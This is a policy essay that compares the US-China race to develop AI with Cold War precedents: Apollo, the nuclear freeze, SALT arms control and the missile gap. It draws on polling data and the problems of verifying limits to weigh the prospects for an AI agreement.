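Public opinion of Apollo has improved since the program ended, and since the 1980s majorities have said that the Moon landing was worth the cost and effort. People now judge Apollo knowing that it succeeded and what it cost. A supporter of the AI race could argue that the public will come to approve of it in the same way, but people would not look back as favorably on a technology race that ended in disaster.

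In September 1963, Kennedy suggested to the United Nations General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. He died two months later, and the two countries continued separately. Harris polls taken after the United States won the race to the Moon found that most Americans favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union on exploring space (62% in August 1970 and 67% in February 1972). In 1981, when relations were bad again, a majority wanted to keep the two space programmes separate, but in 1984 a strong majority favoured talks on a joint mission.

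### The nuclear freeze

By the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, and many Americans wanted both countries to stop building more. Randall Forsberg, who directed a research institute on disarmament, had proposed in 1980 that the two countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In November 1982, voters approved the idea on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where it appeared, according to *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982).

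A New York Times/CBS poll that year found that 72% of Americans supported a freeze at current levels. Support fell to 30% when the pollsters asked about a freeze that would give the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. So more than half of the supporters wanted a freeze only if it left the United States no worse off.

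Recent polls on AI have shown smaller shifts when respondents hear about China. Support for limiting AI fell 16 points in the poll by America's New Majority Project, which presented Chinese leadership as a threat but not as a certain result of the limits. When Public First asked about responsible development even if it meant China taking the lead, 35% chose it, close to the 30% who accepted a Soviet advantage. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since falling behind in nuclear weapons is a more obvious danger than falling behind in AI. But in both cases, a large majority for restraint shrank to about a third when the question described a rival's gain as certain.

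Congress debated whether a nuclear freeze would give the Soviet Union an advantage. Supporters of an immediate freeze thought the two sides were roughly equal. Their opponents, including President Reagan, thought the Soviet Union was ahead in important ways and wanted deep cuts to equal levels first. On 5 August 1982, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 in favor of making the cuts first.

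Counting weapons could not settle whether the United States or the Soviet Union was ahead, because their arsenals were so different. The United States had more warheads and more accurate ICBMs, while the Soviet Union had more launchers, larger missiles and a more recently modernised force. In a May 1982 poll, 47% of Americans thought their country was behind in nuclear strength and 9% thought it was ahead. It is similarly hard to judge who is ahead in AI by comparing American chips with Chinese robots.

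Reagan's officials also argued that a freeze vote would weaken them in negotiations, because the Soviet government could appeal directly to American voters while nobody could put similar pressure on Moscow. Politicians could make the same case about China today. They could also use the race argument whether America is behind or ahead. In 1982 the argument against a freeze was that America was behind, and in 2026 Trump said he wanted no slowdown because America was ahead.

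### Agreement in principle and in practice

There seems to be no comparable figure for support for a freeze when the question included a condition about Soviet cheating, but other polls show that many Americans who distrusted the Soviet Union still wanted agreements with it. In September 1979, 71% of Americans told NBC and the Associated Press that they did not trust the Soviet Union to keep agreements meant to reduce tension, and 62% favoured a new agreement to limit nuclear weapons. At least 33% (71 + 62 − 100) therefore held both views. They may have expected inspections to catch cheating, or thought an agreement with some cheating was better than none. Americans' distrust of the Chinese Communist Party likewise doesn't show that they oppose an agreement on AI.

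Support was weaker for an actual treaty than for the idea of one. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* collects polls on SALT II, a June 1979 treaty that would have capped American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The table compares two of these poll series, in per cent.

| Date | Favour an agreement to limit nuclear weapons | Senate should approve SALT II | Senate should reject SALT II |
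|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1978 | 70 | 42 | 20 |
| April–May 1979 | 68 | 33 | 24 |
| July 1979 | 65 | 31 | 29 |
| September 1979 | 62 | 30 | 39 |
| Autumn 1980 | 70 | 26 | 36 |

Smith attributes the turn against SALT II to publicity about opposition in the Senate and to a row over Soviet troops in Cuba in early autumn 1979. The row can't explain the whole decline, because support had already fallen by 11 points before it began. By late 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 70% again favoured an arms agreement in principle, but only 26% favoured the treaty. Pollsters have asked about AI agreements only in general terms. Support for these could fall in the same way once opponents have a text with concessions to attack.

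The freeze movement also had trouble keeping its support. In a poll for Time magazine soon after the November 1982 votes, 32% saw it as a genuine grass-roots movement, down from 38% in June, and 54% thought it mostly involved habitual protesters. The share who thought the United States had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself had fallen from 71% in October to 59%. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* describes the public's foreign policy priorities as peace and strength, so supporters and opponents of a freeze could each appeal to something voters wanted.

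Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions on four arms control initiatives between 1945 and 1980. He found that opinions with less than 50% support rarely influenced decision-makers, and that those with 60% to 69% usually did. Opinions with 70% to 79% support, a range that includes a majority of 72%, made the political system act. Above 80%, he says, public opinion overcomes all opposition.

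The 72% figure for the freeze does not fit this scale, since the House narrowly chose the alternative and the president opposed an immediate freeze. The 30% who would have accepted a Soviet advantage fits better, because that was the danger politicians were warning about. The scale fits AI even less well. The majorities of 80% or more for safety rules in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls had not produced a federal law by early December 2026. One reason may be that voters rank AI low among their concerns. Graham's initiatives had also reached negotiations, which AI limits have barely done.

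Graham also found that public opinion on arms control was fairly stable and that people did not simply take their views from political elites. If so, years of race talk from Washington may have persuaded fewer voters than its supporters and critics assume. Smith, however, partly credits senators with changing public opinion on SALT II. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the principle of limiting weapons stayed popular while views of a particular treaty, which few people knew much about, were easier to change.

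### Where the comparison holds

With both the German bomb and the missile gap, officials could not see what their rival was doing and assumed it was doing what they would have done. Compton expected the Germans to build a bomb because the Americans thought one was possible. CIA analysts expected the Soviet Union to build ICBMs quickly because it could, and because they thought the missiles would be very valuable to it. Americans may be making the same mistake if they think China must be racing to AGI because leading American companies are.

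But false alarms are easier to recognise afterwards. In the summer of 1942 nobody in Washington could have known that Germany was about to give up on building a bomb, so stopping the American project would have been a gamble on what Germany would do. The Germans made the opposite mistake and assumed that no rival could succeed. These cases are therefore a better reason to keep looking for evidence about whether China is racing than to assume that it isn't. They also support deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to slow down, which Groves never did.

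The missile gap also shows that a rival's statements can mislead. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength to win respect and deter an attack. A Chinese company looking for investors could exaggerate what its models can do, while the Chinese government could understate the country's progress to avoid tighter chip controls. American assessments have their own bias. The Arms Control Association notes that the US government often has foreign missile defences assessed by firms that could win contracts to counter them. American AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they tell officials how close China is.

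### Where it breaks down

Governments paid for the atomic bomb, the missiles and Apollo, and could stop the work by cutting its budget. In 1982, a nuclear freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion Reagan had requested for strategic forces for the following year, and supporters pointed to the saving. Private companies pay for most AI development, so governments could not end the companies' work by cutting a budget. Slowing AI would save taxpayers little and would reduce the companies' revenue.

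Drexel observes in *Promethean Rivalry* that the nuclear and space programmes had comparatively specific goals, whereas AI speeds up changes in many fields at once. A freeze on warheads would not have removed anything people used at home or at work, but a strict limit on AI might delay a medicine or product that voters want, although it might also protect their jobs. Voters can also judge AI partly from their own experience of it, which they could not do with nuclear missiles.

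Arms control worked best for things that each side could count. Negotiators in the 1970s limited missile launchers instead of warheads because satellites and other remote methods could detect launchers. Lowenthal and Freedman explain that a freeze would have been harder to check. Inspectors could have monitored deployment and full missile tests fairly well, but not component tests, and production would have been hard to observe without visits to Soviet factories. Most limits on AI would be similarly hard to check. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't show whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving customers.

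In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that controlling AI would require each side to let the other see its military and economic secrets. They propose instead to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that requires markings, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Companies would have a reason to join if those outside lost access to rich markets. The scheme would reduce one source of the security dilemma, but it would not slow the development of civilian AI, and a government could still cheat by training a military system on unmarked machines.

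Deterrence would also be less reliable than it was with nuclear weapons, because threats of retaliation are weaker when an attacker expects to stay hidden. A missile attack would have been obvious, and the victim would have known whom to strike back at. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that a country could try to stop a rival's AGI project by hacking, sabotage or assassination and hope that nobody traced the attack.

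The Moon race had a clear goal, and it ended when Americans landed there. AI has no agreed equivalent, so nobody can say when it would be safe to stop. The editors of the collection let contributors choose their own definitions of AGI and of a race, and they cite an article that describes five separate AI races between the United States and China. In lacking a clear end point, AI is more like the nuclear arms race, which neither side could finish.

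### What Cold War competition achieved

Competition with the Soviet Union also brought benefits. Drexel argues that the Moon landing won the United States admiration around the world and that Soviet-American work in space, a rare area of cooperation, sped up science. Drexel wants the United States to extend its lead in AI as far as it can, arguing that China is unlikely to cooperate on much and that two nearly equal rivals would drag each other's standards down. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the last point with a model in which closely matched teams take the fewest precautions.

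The nuclear race suggests that a large lead may not last. Drexel acknowledges that America's decisive nuclear advantage was very short-lived and that nuclear energy gave neither country much of an economic boost. The main limits on nuclear weapons came after the Soviet Union had caught up. SALT I, the first big agreement, took effect in 1972. It restricted each side's missile defences and capped launchers at 1,710 for the United States and 2,348 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number because it could put more warheads on each missile.

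These limits were popular and partly survived after relations broke down. Harris found that 69% of Americans in 1970 and 74% in early 1972 favoured an agreement to restrict missile defences. The Senate never approved SALT II, but the United States said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and Moscow reportedly took the same position.

Supporters of competition answer that the Soviet Union negotiated only because America kept building weapons. Reagan's officials argued in 1982 that new weapons would give Moscow a reason to bargain. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, after the United States had put its own in Europe. That sequence fits the argument, but the change of Soviet leader in 1985 is another possible cause, and there is no way to know what would have happened without the new missiles.

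The same strategy would be riskier with AI if a lead can grow quickly. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, so a few hundred extra missiles changed little and both governments could safely wait for a deal. A country that fears its rival's lead in AI will soon be decisive may not wait. If leads stay small, the two countries may reach rough parity in AI too, and an agreement would be easier.
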